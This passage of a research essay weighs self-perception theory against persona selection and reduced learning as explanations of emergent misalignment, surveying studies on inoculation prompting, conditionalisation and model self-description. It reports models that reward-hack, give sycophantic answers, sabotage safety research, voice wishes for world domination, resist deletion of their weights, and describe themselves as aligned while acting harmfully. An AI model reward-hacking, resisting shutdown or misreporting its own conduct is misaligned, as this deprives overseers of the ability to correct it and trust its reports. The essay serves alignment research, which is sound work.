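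Surprising answers might then cause harm simply because they move the model further from its earlier training. A follow-up, *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), counts somewhat against this explanation. It kept the theme but rewrote the answers in the language of meditative traditions that deny any division between self and world. These answers were slightly more surprising at the start of training, at about 7 nats, yet the model trained on them produced far fewer harmful answers and, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, tended to reply that power is an illusion.

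A critic pointed out that the model may have learned only the meditative style and ignored the excrement, and nobody checked whether it had. This is a fair objection to the claim that the style cancelled the harm. It matters less for the question of surprise, because a large change in the model still produced little harm. Both the style the model learned and how much it had to change seem to have mattered.

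Training on swear words provides similar evidence. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on about 2,000 factual answers that another model had rewritten with frequent swearing. An automatic grader rated many of its answers as misaligned, but it marked down swearing even when told to ignore it. The researcher then read the 75 worst-rated answers and judged 10 clearly malicious and two merely selfish. The model trained on the original, polite answers produced no malicious ones. Most of the swearing model's answers were rude, blunt or politically radical, much like those of a person who swears a lot.

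These results count against the claim that a model must perceive harmful intent to become broadly misaligned. They are weaker evidence against Bem's self-perception theory itself, which only requires that people infer their attitudes from their behavior. A man who keeps telling people how much he likes music they hate could conclude that he enjoys annoying them. But the theory doesn't explain why someone who enjoys annoying people would also recommend crime. Persona selection can explain this if the texts a model learned from tend to give both habits to the same characters.

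Unless researchers collect ratings in advance, a defender of the theory could also find a character to fit the result of every odd training set. People shown only the training answers might well call the crude assistant childish, which does not obviously lead to hacking a government. They would probably call the swearing assistant rude, and the model trained on its answers did turn out roughly that way.

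A commenter on Woodruff's post proposed testing intent more directly by having the assistant state its unpopular tastes sheepishly. Someone who names an unfashionable band with a smirk seems to want a reaction, while someone who sheepishly admits to liking it just likes the band. If the sheepish version caused much less misalignment than the smirking one, the apparent wish to provoke would matter. If both caused the same amount, the unpopular taste itself would be the more likely cause.

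## Justification: telling a model that cheating is allowed

The users in the educational control gave the assistant a good reason to write insecure code. If that reason kept the model well behaved, self-perception theory predicts that broad misalignment will fall steadily as the training prompts offer better reasons, because the model should infer less about its own character when it has a stronger outside reason for its behaviour.

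Predicting the order of several conditions in advance is a stricter test than predicting which of two will cause more harm. A guess between two conditions is right half the time, but five conditions can come out in 120 different orders, so a guessed ranking has only a 1 in 120 chance of being right. The predicted ranking could come from blind ratings of how well each prompt excuses the behaviour.

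### Asking Claude to cheat

Reward hacking means scoring well on a test by cheating, for example by writing a program that returns the expected answers to the known test cases without solving the problem. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that when the company trained its model Claude to cheat on coding tasks, Claude also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. When the company explicitly asked for the cheating during training, Claude did not express this desire.

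Anthropic explains this in much the same way Kelley would have. Someone who cheats without being asked may well be subversive or malicious, but cheating on request isn't a sign of malice. The company compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

The result goes in the direction that discounting predicts, but it compares only requested and unrequested cheating, so it doesn't show how the effect varies with the strength of the justification. In the school play analogy, the child has an outside reason for bullying, because a teacher assigned the part, and is also pretending to be someone else. A request to cheat might protect Claude in either way, or by making cheating likely before training starts. Comparing different wordings of the request can help tell these explanations apart.

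### Prompts that excuse, request or describe

Two papers from October 2025 share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, the name of a method that adds an instruction during training only. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues mainly study broad misalignment in GPT-4.1. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues mainly study whether smaller models pick up the bad habit shown in the training answers, such as writing code that works only on the visible test case.

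| What the training prompt does | Training answers | Result without the prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the assistant malicious and evil | Insecure code | Almost no broad misalignment | Tan and colleagues |
| States that the assistant's code often has a subtle error | Insecure code | Broad misalignment greatly reduced | Tan and colleagues |
| States that users often ask for code | Insecure code | Broad misalignment remains | Tan and colleagues |
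| Explains that only passing the visible test counts | Code that cheats the test | Less cheating | Wichers and colleagues |
| Orders code that fails on all other inputs | Code that cheats the test | Less cheating | Wichers and colleagues |
| Explains that only using Python 3 counts | Code that cheats the test | Much worse than the two prompts above | Wichers and colleagues |

The Python 3 prompt is a good control because its wording is almost the same as that of the prompt about passing the visible test, but it excuses something irrelevant. To reduce cheating, a prompt therefore has to concern the bad behaviour. It does not have to excuse that behaviour, since ordering the model to write code that fails on other inputs, without giving a reason, also reduced cheating.

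The most effective prompt against broad misalignment, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", is even harder to describe as a justification. It attributes the insecure code to bad character, which is the conclusion that discounting is supposed to prevent. Tan and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the prompt works by "explaining away" the malign intent the model would otherwise infer from the data.

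A defender of self-perception theory could reply that the prompt assigns a role, and that an assigned role is an outside cause. But "You are evil" assigns much the same role, and it was much less effective than either prompt containing the word "malicious". If people rated the two kinds of prompt as equally good excuses, the theory could not explain the difference.

An experiment on sycophancy gives better evidence that reasons matter. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer to a maths problem and the assistant praises and confirms it. The trained model also tended to confirm wrong answers. Telling the model during training that the user's answer was correct gave it a good reason to confirm the answer, and most prompts that did this reduced the tendency. Ordering the model to say that the user was correct worked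 poorly.

In another experiment, Llama 3 8B learned to predict restaurant ratings from reviews, and every training review that mentioned ambience had a high rating. Stating this pattern in the training prompt made the model rely on it less than ordering the model to rate such reviews higher did. In both experiments, stating a fact that made the training answer reasonable worked better than ordering the model to give that answer.

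However, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy far more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", though neither gives a reason. Both experiments also measured whether a model kept the habit it was trained on, whereas self-perception theory concerns what the model concludes about its own character.

### Less error to learn from

The rival explanation already raised for orders doesn't depend on the model having an excuse for cheating. Training changes the weights less when an instruction has already made the training answer likely. For example, if the instruction raises the probability of the next word from 0.02 to 0.9, there is much less error to correct. The model's behavior therefore also changes less in conversations without the instruction.

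Something similar can happen in reinforcement learning. Many training methods reinforce an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average for other attempts at the same task. If a request leads nearly every attempt to cheat, cheating scores little better than the average, so training barely reinforces it. Anthropic's result with Claude could therefore have the same cause.

Wichers and colleagues put the idea into an equation:

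Change without the instruction = k × (level the training data rewards − level the instruction already produces)

Both levels measure how strongly the model shows a trait. The factor k is the effect of training when the instruction is absent, divided by its effect when the instruction is present. As an invented example, suppose the untrained model shows a trait 10% of the time normally and 70% of the time when instructed. Training with the instruction raises the instructed rate to 90%, a gain of 20 points. If k is 0.8, the rate without the instruction rises by 16 points, to 26%. If the instruction had already produced the trait 90% of the time, training would not change either rate. In a test on GPT-4.1 mini with traits such as brevity and playfulness, k was usually close to 1.

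This account predicts almost the same dose-response curve as discounting, because a good reason for a behaviour usually makes the behaviour more likely. The next table extends the earlier calculation, again with invented numbers. The second and third columns give the probabilities that a bad assistant and a good assistant, respectively, write the flaw. The initial loss is the negative natural logarithm of the flaw's overall probability.

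| Training prompt | Bad assistant | Good assistant | Likelihood ratio | Initial loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no reason | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 3.9 |
| Gives a weak reason | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Gives a strong reason | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.1 |
| Shows that the assistant could not have noticed the flaw | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Calls the assistant malicious | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.7 |

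Discounting depends on the likelihood ratio, and reduced learning depends on the loss. The likelihood ratio and the loss fall together in the first three rows, so even a perfect dose-response curve there would not distinguish the two explanations. They make different predictions for the last two rows. If the assistant could not have noticed the flaw, for instance because it relied on a faulty library supplied by the user, the flaw is no evidence about its character but is still hard to predict, so the loss stays high. Discounting then predicts no change of character, while reduced learning predicts as much change as when no reason is given.

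The prompt that calls the assistant malicious lowers the loss without excusing the flaw. It raises the prior probability of a bad character from 2% to 98%, so the model expects the flaw, but the flaw is still 50 times as likely from a bad assistant as from a good one. This prompt is the closest to the one that Tan and colleagues found so effective, which favours reduced learning over discounting as the explanation. Persona selection can also explain their result, because the prompt has already selected a bad character and training does not need to.

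Another experiment in the same paper suggests the same thing. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it loved owls, had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers, and trained another copy on the lists. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10% before training. Adding "You hate owls" to the training prompts prevented the increase, while a prompt about loving birds did not. Telling the model that it hates owls gives it no reason to love them, but any mention of owls might make those particular numbers more likely. The researchers suspect that the effect comes from the word itself.

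The evidence for reduced learning is also imperfect. Wichers and colleagues checked whether the prompts that best elicited a bad behaviour before training also best prevented the model from learning it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. In a fifth, with the base version of Qwen 2, no prompt elicited cheating before training, yet the prompts still reduced it afterwards. With Mixtral, a prompt that included an example of a cheating solution also elicited no cheating but worked well in training.

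These exceptions may be less serious than they look. A prompt that raises the probability of a particular cheating answer from one in a million to one in a thousand lowers the loss on that answer by 6.9 nats, but a test of a few hundred answers would probably still show no cheating. It would be better to measure the loss on the actual training answers. Three prompts in the maths experiment are harder to explain, because they elicited a lot of sycophancy but did little to prevent the model from learning it.

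Any explanation based on reduced learning also has to account for why the GPT-4.1 models trained with the "malicious" prompt still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed. If the prompt had reduced all learning, the models should also have learned less about writing insecure code. A plausible answer is that the prompt makes malice in general more likely but does little to predict a specific flaw in a specific program, so the model still has to learn to write the flawed code. A defender of discounting could equally say that the prompt keeps the model from inferring that it has a malicious character but doesn't stop it from learning to write insecure code.

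### A reason learned in advance

One way to test whether reasons matter is to keep the training prompt the same and change what the model has learned about it. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, did this by giving an invented token a meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

The researchers used NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. They first trained it on about 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems with a quarantine mode, named by the invented token. The systems behaved well except in this mode, where they gave harmful advice or misbehaved in other ways so that safety researchers could study the failures. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations containing risky financial, medical and sporting advice, with a system prompt (a standing instruction)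 that placed the assistant in quarantine mode.

Without the token at test time, the average misalignment rate on six out-of-domain tests was 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but without the documents that explained them. On new requests for risky advice, the rates were 0.21 and 0.49. A reason that appeared only in the earlier documents seems to have limited what the model learned much later.

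But the documents also contained many examples of bad advice given in quarantine mode, which would make such advice more likely in that mode. O'Brien and colleagues tested the role of the content with three other sets of documents. In two of them, AI systems in quarantine mode steered every conversation to a fixed topic, which was baking in one set and the Golden Gate Bridge in the other. The third set described a mode that changed nothing.

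These harmless sets lowered the out-of-domain rate by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for the documents on unsafe behaviour. So roughly two thirds of the broad improvement did not require documents that excused harm. The content mattered more for risky advice itself, which fell by about 9 points with the harmless sets and 32 with the documents on unsafe behaviour. It also mattered more when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous answers, because the harmless sets then did not keep misalignment from spreading.

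The effect did not grow steadily with the amount of explanatory material either. Training on 10 million tokens of documents about unsafe behaviour had little effect. The out-of-domain rate was lowest, at 0.19, with 300 million tokens, and was 0.26 with 1.8 billion. More documents do not necessarily make a stronger excuse, since each one also shows an AI system behaving badly. The method did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. An ordinary inoculation prompt did about as well on the out-of-domain tests and better on risky advice.

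A label can keep a trained behavior from spreading to other prompts without excusing the behavior. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it continued to speak Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, it spoke German as Bob too. The Alice prompt made German expected but gave no justification for speaking it.

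### Behaviour tied to a particular prompt

The harmless documents may have helped because the model associated its bad advice with a distinctive feature of the prompts. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, calls this conditionalisation. If every training example begins with the same sentence, the model can learn to show a trait only after that sentence, regardless of what the sentence means.

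Riché and Warncke found that some irrelevant prompts reduced broad misalignment. One reduced it substantially in a model trained on insecure code, and one about a chess player reduced it partly in a model trained on bad medical advice. Using a different ordinary system prompt at test time also lowered the rate in the model trained on insecure code. But the irrelevant prompts that Tan and colleagues tried with GPT-4.1 did not reduce misalignment. Riché and Warncke used weaker models. They also did only one training run for each condition, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance.

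Their results with paraphrases are more important for the theory. When they replaced one fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, the reduction in misalignment after training on insecure code disappeared. A paraphrase gives the same reason, so discounting predicts that it should work as well as the original. A paraphrase should also make the bad answers about as likely as the original does, so the simple version of reduced learning makes the same wrong prediction. Conditionalisation explains the result easily, because the model no longer has a fixed sentence to tie the behaviour to.

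Paraphrasing does not always remove the benefit. O'Brien and colleagues used 64 versions of their inoculation prompt, and inoculation still worked well. Sixty-four versions may be few enough for a model to learn as a group, or the much larger Nemotron model may recognise what they have in common.

To separate discounting from reduced learning, researchers could measure the loss on the insecure code under many candidate prompts before training, then pick pairs of prompts with equal loss, only one of which justifies the code. One prompt might explain that trainees need a flawed example, while the other describes the flaw in enough detail to make the code equally likely but gives no reason for it. Discounting predicts less misalignment with the first prompt, while reduced learning predicts no difference.

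Matching the prompts only at the start of training may not be enough, because one of them might help the model learn the answers faster. The researchers should also compare the loss during training. They should use many wordings of each prompt so that no single sentence becomes a trigger.

### What brings the behaviour back

All three explanations also have to account for how models behave when a test prompt resembles the training prompts. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, each time with the prompt that calls the assistant malicious and evil. In the smaller model, the misalignment rate was 1.2% without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt.

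The researchers then tried 18 system prompts, including "You give good advice" and "You are an advisor", to find which property of a prompt best predicted the misalignment rate. They compared the model's hidden state, the set of internal numbers it has computed just before it starts to answer, with the average state during training. The similarity between these states correlated with misalignment at 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. The similarity in meaning between the training and test prompts, as measured by a separate model, gave correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

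Kwon and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and that changing the hidden state might not change the behaviour. Some of the prompts, such as "You give bad advice", ask fairly directly for harmful answers. These prompts could raise the rate of such answers even in a model that had learned nothing bad, and the correlation doesn't correct for this because it uses the total rate, not the increase over the original model.

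Prompts with the opposite meaning can bring the behaviour back too. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" caused some broad misalignment in models that had learned to write insecure code under the "malicious" prompt. In O'Brien and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments, telling the model that it was *not* in quarantine mode often had the same effect, though this varied widely between training runs. Dubiński and colleagues' result with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters fits the same pattern.

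This is a problem for a theory about reasons, because a statement that the permission does not apply cannot excuse bad advice the way permission can. If the excuse had kept the model from inferring a bad character, a request for secure code should not have brought the misalignment back. Reduced learning has a similar problem as an explanation, because the models clearly learned a good deal. With a prompt that mentioned an ordinary "quarantine mode", without the invented token, fine-tuning on risky advice raised the out-of-domain misalignment rate from 0.02 to 0.37. The words "simulation" and "sandbox" gave rates of 0.33 and 0.27 after fine-tuning.

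A defender of self-perception theory could treat the hidden state as the model's interpretation of its circumstances. Bem's theory concerns circumstances as a person perceives them, and two prompts that look different to a human reader may produce similar hidden states in a model. "You write secure code" might produce much the same state as the training examples because both involve an assistant, code and security. This would explain why the behaviour returns, but only if the shared topic matters more than whether the prompt gives permission.

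Meaning does matter to these states, however. Kwon and colleagues also trained models to answer in capital letters while instructing them to do so. Similarity between hidden states predicted when the capitals would return, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while the correlations for similarity between the texts were slightly negative. One test prompt, "Do not write in uppercase", resembles the training instruction in wording and topic but probably did not bring the capitals back.

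Researchers could directly test whether the states reflect a reason by comparing prompts that permit cheating with nearly identical prompts that forbid it. If the states clearly differed and only the permissive prompts brought back the misalignment, the model would at least be responding to permission. If both kinds of prompt produced similar states and similar misalignment, discounting would poorly describe what the model had learned.

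## Self-description: what misaligned models say about themselves

Self-perception theory holds that a model fine-tuned on bad behaviour draws a conclusion about its own character and then acts on it. If so, the fine-tuning should change how the model describes itself, and changing that self-description by other means should change how the model behaves.

A correlation between self-description and behaviour supports only the first half of this prediction. Persona selection implies the same correlation, because a model playing a villain would give villainous advice and answer questions about itself as a villain would. An actor playing Iago deceives Othello and tells the audience that he is a deceiver, but what he tells the audience does not cause the deception.

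### Self-ratings before and after realignment

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned the full, mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to realign the models by training them on correct answers to the same trivia questions or on secure code.

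At each stage, the researchers scored the model's harmfulness, intentions and self-assessment from 0 to 1. To measure harmfulness, they gave the model 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice, and scored the worst of ten answers to each. To measure intentions, they had it choose between a harmless and a harmful option in hypothetical situations. To measure self-assessment, they had it rate its own harmfulness in four formats. In one indirect format, the model answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

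The original models scored near zero. The table gives the later averages across the three sizes.

| Training | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, harmfulness correlated with intentions at 0.90 and with self-assessment at 0.79, while intentions and self-assessment correlated at 0.89. Much of this is probably due to the large difference between the original models and the misaligned ones, so the correlations are weaker evidence about whether self-ratings can distinguish one misaligned model from another.

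Vaugrante and colleagues concede that a model trained on misaligned data may learn to describe itself as misaligned without examining itself. It would then acquire the self-description together with the harmful persona. Bem's theory does not require the model to have special access to its inner states, but it does require the model to draw a conclusion about its character before it becomes broadly harmful. The researchers measured self-descriptions and harmful behavior only after each round of training had finished, so their results cannot show which came first.

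A further problem is that the self-ratings and stated intentions of the smaller models, mini and nano, improved after realignment, but their answers stayed fairly harmful. The published averages imply that harmfulness in the two smaller trivia models fell only from about 0.67 to 0.55. If a model's view of itself drives its behaviour, their behaviour should have improved too.

The scoring may explain part of this gap. If the chance of a harmful answer to some prompt falls from 50% to 10%, the chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful falls only from 99.9% to 65%. The self-ratings are averages, so they could reflect much more of an improvement than the worst-of-ten score does. Averaging the scores of all ten answers as well would show how much of the gap remains.

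### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* reports a sharper mismatch. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six sets of bad examples, then showed each model descriptions of a well-behaved and a harmful AI system and asked which it resembled more. They later repeated the test with Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful system.

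| Training set | Qwen 2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 14% |

The difference does not match how harmful the models were. Given ten attempts at each prompt, the first three Qwen models gave a harmful answer to 87–93% of the prompts. The legal and security models did so for 92% and 97%, yet they always chose the well-behaved system. The insecure-code model did so for 65%.

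In another test, each model saw one of its own answers next to a rewrite that made a harmful answer harmless or a harmless answer harmful, and had to pick the one it was more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The financial model picked its own harmful answers 99% of the time and its own harmless ones no more often than chance. Each model mostly picked the answer that fitted the character it claimed to have, and neither seems to have recognised its own writing.

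The mismatch is only partial, despite the zeros. Each choice in the Qwen test is the majority answer from ten runs, which hides occasional contrary answers. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the three models that chose the well-behaved system rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. Their self-descriptions had moved in the predicted direction, but not far enough to change a choice between two extremes. GPT-4.1's average self-rating after training on insecure code was similar, at 0.36.

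### Stated and acted self-views

These results count against the simplest version of the theory, in which a model reaches one conclusion about its character and both its conduct and its self-description follow from it. The mismatch in the insecure-code case is especially awkward because the theory was brought in to explain that case.

A defender could reply that a model's stated view of itself differs from the view it acts on, just as a person may sincerely call himself generous but never act generously. There is independent evidence that models' self-reports are poor. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlation was 0.24, but their answers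 about capable AI agents in general predicted their own behaviour just as well (0.28). The models also gave more flattering answers about themselves, understating harmful behaviour by 0.15 relative to their answers to the same questions about AI agents in general.

A flattering habit of this kind could have survived in the legal and security models, but that does not explain why it disappeared in the financial model. Blandfort and Pawar also tested how well models predict differences between situations. A model could predict these poorly and still accurately describe itself as more harmful overall. If self-reports are too unreliable to be evidence against the theory, the correlations in the GPT-4.1 study are not evidence for it either.

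Separating stated from acted self-views also creates a problem for Bem's theory, which began as an explanation of what people report. In the one-dollar experiment, Bem explained the ratings that participants gave an interviewer. If a model's ratings no longer count as evidence, the only remaining sign of its acted self-view is the harmful behaviour that the self-view is supposed to explain. The theory identifies no other evidence to look for, since it gives no exact procedure for inferring a self-view from behaviour.

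To keep the theory testable, a defender would have to name another measure in advance, such as a pattern in the model's internal activity. The Qwen researchers made a preliminary attempt. They found that the direction in the model's activity that tracked harmful answers was nearly at right angles to the one that tracked self-assessment. This counts against the idea that a single self-view underlies both. However, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles anyway, and two separately encoded things can still affect each other.

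### Changing the self-description

Testing the second half of the prediction requires an experiment that changes a model's self-description and then measures its behaviour. The Qwen researchers did something close to this when they trained models to claim consciousness before training them on bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained on the bad advice alone, but gave harmful answers at nearly the same rate. This result counts against the theory, which predicts that changing the self-description will change behaviour, although the training concerned consciousness rather than moral character.

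Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, had more success with identity. They trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to: the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They excluded any statement that expressed a wish, intention or value judgement. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. For parts the models had not been trained to identify with, average resistance fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the training did not make them more protective in general.

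So a self-description can change a model's choices without any examples of the behaviour. But the self-description was closely related to the choices tested. The training text described the model as ending when its weights no longer exist, and the test involved destroying them. The tests were also multiple-choice scenarios, and each version of a model was trained only once. A closer test of Bem's theory would train a model to call itself careless about users' safety and then see what it suggests to a bored user.

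### Training a model to recognise its own writing

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) intervened on misaligned models more directly in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*. Their self-recognition training used 2,000 examples. In each, the model saw a news article and two summaries, one by itself and one by Claude, and had to pick its own. Earlier training on bad examples had reduced accuracy on this task to about chance in nearly every case.

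Self-recognition training reversed the misalignment that GPT-4.1 showed after learning to express unpopular tastes. The model's average score on four tests of misalignment fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. But training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions lowered the score to the same range, so reversal does not require the model to learn anything about itself. In Qwen2.5-32B, self-recognition was the least effective of the four kinds of training.

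Further training on a word-counting task partly reversed the misalignment that training on unpopular tastes had caused in Qwen, but had no effect on misalignment from bad medical advice. Training on unpopular tastes had made the model worse at counting words, while training on bad medical advice had made it better. Tagade and colleagues take this as partial evidence that reversal works by restoring damaged abilities. The result at least rules out the idea that any further harmless training is enough to reverse misalignment.

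Self-recognition training had a small advantage when used for prevention. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the harmless training before training it on unpopular tastes, all four kinds of harmless training lowered average misalignment, but only self-recognition lowered it on every test. In Qwen, training on correct financial and medical advice increased the misalignment that risky financial advice later caused. In a third model, Seed-OSS-36B, correct medical advice protected against risky financial advice better than self-recognition did.

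These comparisons make it unlikely that all earlier harmless training protects a model equally well. They do not show that the protection comes from learning about the *self*, because none of the other tasks required the model to tell two writers apart. Training the model to distinguish Claude's summaries from those of another company's model would be a better control.

The researchers also trained models on the articles, summaries and questions from self-recognition training, but with randomly assigned answers. This identity-confusion training made misalignment worse in Qwen and Seed, whether it came before or after the bad examples. OpenAI's safety checks rejected the GPT-4.1 versions, so there are no scores for them. Reading summaries or answering questions about authorship cannot explain the harm, because self-recognition training included both. The random answers might explain it, because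 they reward the model for ignoring the question. Training on random answers to "Which summary is longer?" would test this.

Even if confusion about identity does cause the harm, it may not be the cause Bem's theory predicts, because a model that picks the wrong summary has learned nothing about whether it is good or bad. Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment destabilises the model's good character instead of giving it a coherent bad one. Their evidence is that most misaligned models, when asked "Who are you?" 100 times, gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes the related proposal that a model may lose some of its ability to keep different characters distinct.

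If a model had inferred that it has a bad character, it should presumably describe itself fairly consistently. But these answers concern names and developers, and a model might be inconsistent about those while still having a stable view of its character. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code also gave mostly stable answers about its identity, unless the researchers told it to reply as a Python string. So emergent misalignment can occur without unstable answers to ordinary questions, at least in the original case of insecure code. The interventions on self-modelling also worked less well in that case.

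Another result comes closest to the second half of the prediction. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original GPT-4.1 on the misaligned model's answers to questions about itself. The copy became slightly more misaligned overall than the model that had learned the unpopular tastes directly. Training on the original GPT-4.1's self-reports did not have a similar effect, so merely training a model to talk about itself is not the cause.

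But other text from the misaligned model might have caused misalignment just as well. The self-reports could have passed it on through patterns unrelated to what they claim, like the number lists that passed on a love of owls. To rule this out, the researchers could train a third copy on the misaligned model's harmless answers about a topic like geography. If the self-reports caused misalignment and the harmless answers didn't, the content of the self-reports would probably matter.

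### A better-behaved model is not more resistant

Bem proposed that people infer their attitudes from their own behavior when their inner cues are weak. If this applies to models, a model with a firmly good character should learn less about itself from bad training answers than a model whose character is less firmly good.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) produced models that can be used to test this. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they pretrained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on different amounts of text about AI. In scenarios that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the ordinary version chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. A version that had also read many synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well chose it 9% of the time. Much of the difference survived later safety training, after which the rates were 34% and 9% when a prompt told the models to be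 helpful, honest and harmless.

The researchers then fine-tuned four versions on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. If a low rate of misaligned choices indicates a strong inner cue, Bem's condition fails this test.

That assumption is doubtful, because a model can behave well most of the time without holding firmly to a good character, just as a polite new employee can pick up bad manners within a week. The documents also described AI systems in general, mostly in situations involving deception or power, so they may have given the model few cues about how it treats a user who wants medical advice.

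The probability formula suggests another reason for the null result. Suppose, very roughly, that the rates of 45% and 9% are prior probabilities of a bad character. The prior odds then differ by a factor of about 8.3. If every training example counts separately, even the likelihood ratio of 1.06 from the earlier example of requested code makes up this difference in about 40 examples, and fine-tuning sets usually contain thousands. On this version of the theory, a better starting point should hardly matter, so the result counts against Bem's condition more than against the idea that models infer their character from their behaviour.

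The model's state before fine-tuning is also relevant. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity that each test question produced in Qwen models before fine-tuning, then used it to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. These predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. Some questions may invite harmful answers from any model, so this is weak evidence about character. But it shows that an earlier state can influence which questions get misaligned answers, even if it does not change how much misalignment there is overall.

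OpenAI's comparison of o3-mini with and without safety training fits Bem's condition better than the pretraining result does, but the two are hard to compare because neither study measured how strong the models' inner cues were. Researchers could measure this by asking a model about its character in many wordings, arguing with its answers, and recording how often the answers change. Bem's condition would predict that, among models that behave equally well before fine-tuning, those with the most stable answers become the least misaligned.

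## Rival accounts that need no self-perception

Persona selection is the closest rival to self-perception. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic stated it most fully in February 2026. On this account, the characters a model learned in pretraining give it a range of hypotheses about what the assistant is like. Each later training example, a request with the assistant's answer, is evidence that raises the probability of hypotheses that fit the answer and lowers the probability of the rest. Several characters remain possible after training, so chance and the wording of a prompt still affect which one appears in a given conversation.

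Persona selection uses the same odds formula as self-perception, but with more than two characters. Anthropic names three that a hidden flaw in code makes more likely: a malicious person, a subversive one who sabotages users, and a generally sarcastic one. Anthropic does not list a careless programmer, whom the same evidence may favour even more. Persona selection therefore shares a weakness of Bem's theory, because its prediction depends on which characters a researcher considers and how likely each is to write the code.

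### Where the two accounts agree and differ

Orders, good reasons and openness about the flaw bring the likelihood ratio closer to one. Persona selection therefore predicts the same effects of choice, justification and intent as self-perception does.

If careful experiments found all three effects, accounts without inference about character would be hard to defend. Overtraining, for example, does not explain why the same code should do less damage when a teacher asks for it. (Reduced learning could still explain the first two effects.) But none of the three effects would favour Bem's theory over persona selection.

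Two results that Anthropic cites do favour persona selection. In one, a model trained to use archaic bird names sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying for example that the United States has 38 states. Bem's theory is about attitudes and emotions, so it doesn't cover this. In the other, researchers trained a model to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. Told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator. Self-perception doesn't explain the change, because the model had practised only good behaviour, but it had learned the character's history in pretraining. Self-perception might still contribute to emergent misalignment, but something like persona selection seems to be needed anyway.

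The accounts may differ on whether authorship matters. In Bem's theory, the evidence must be one's own behaviour, whereas in persona selection it can be any text about the assistant. Anthropic describes a model trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to reply as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Researchers could test the difference by presenting the same insecure code as either the assistant's work or another AI system's. Bem's theory predicts that the second version would have little effect on the assistant. Persona selection allows some effect, because the assistant draws on what the model has learned about AI systems in general.

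The two accounts may also differ on the role of inner cues. In persona selection, a firm starting belief in the assistant's good character only delays misalignment. Bem's theory applies only when inner cues are weak, so a model with strong cues should stay well behaved however many bad examples it sees.

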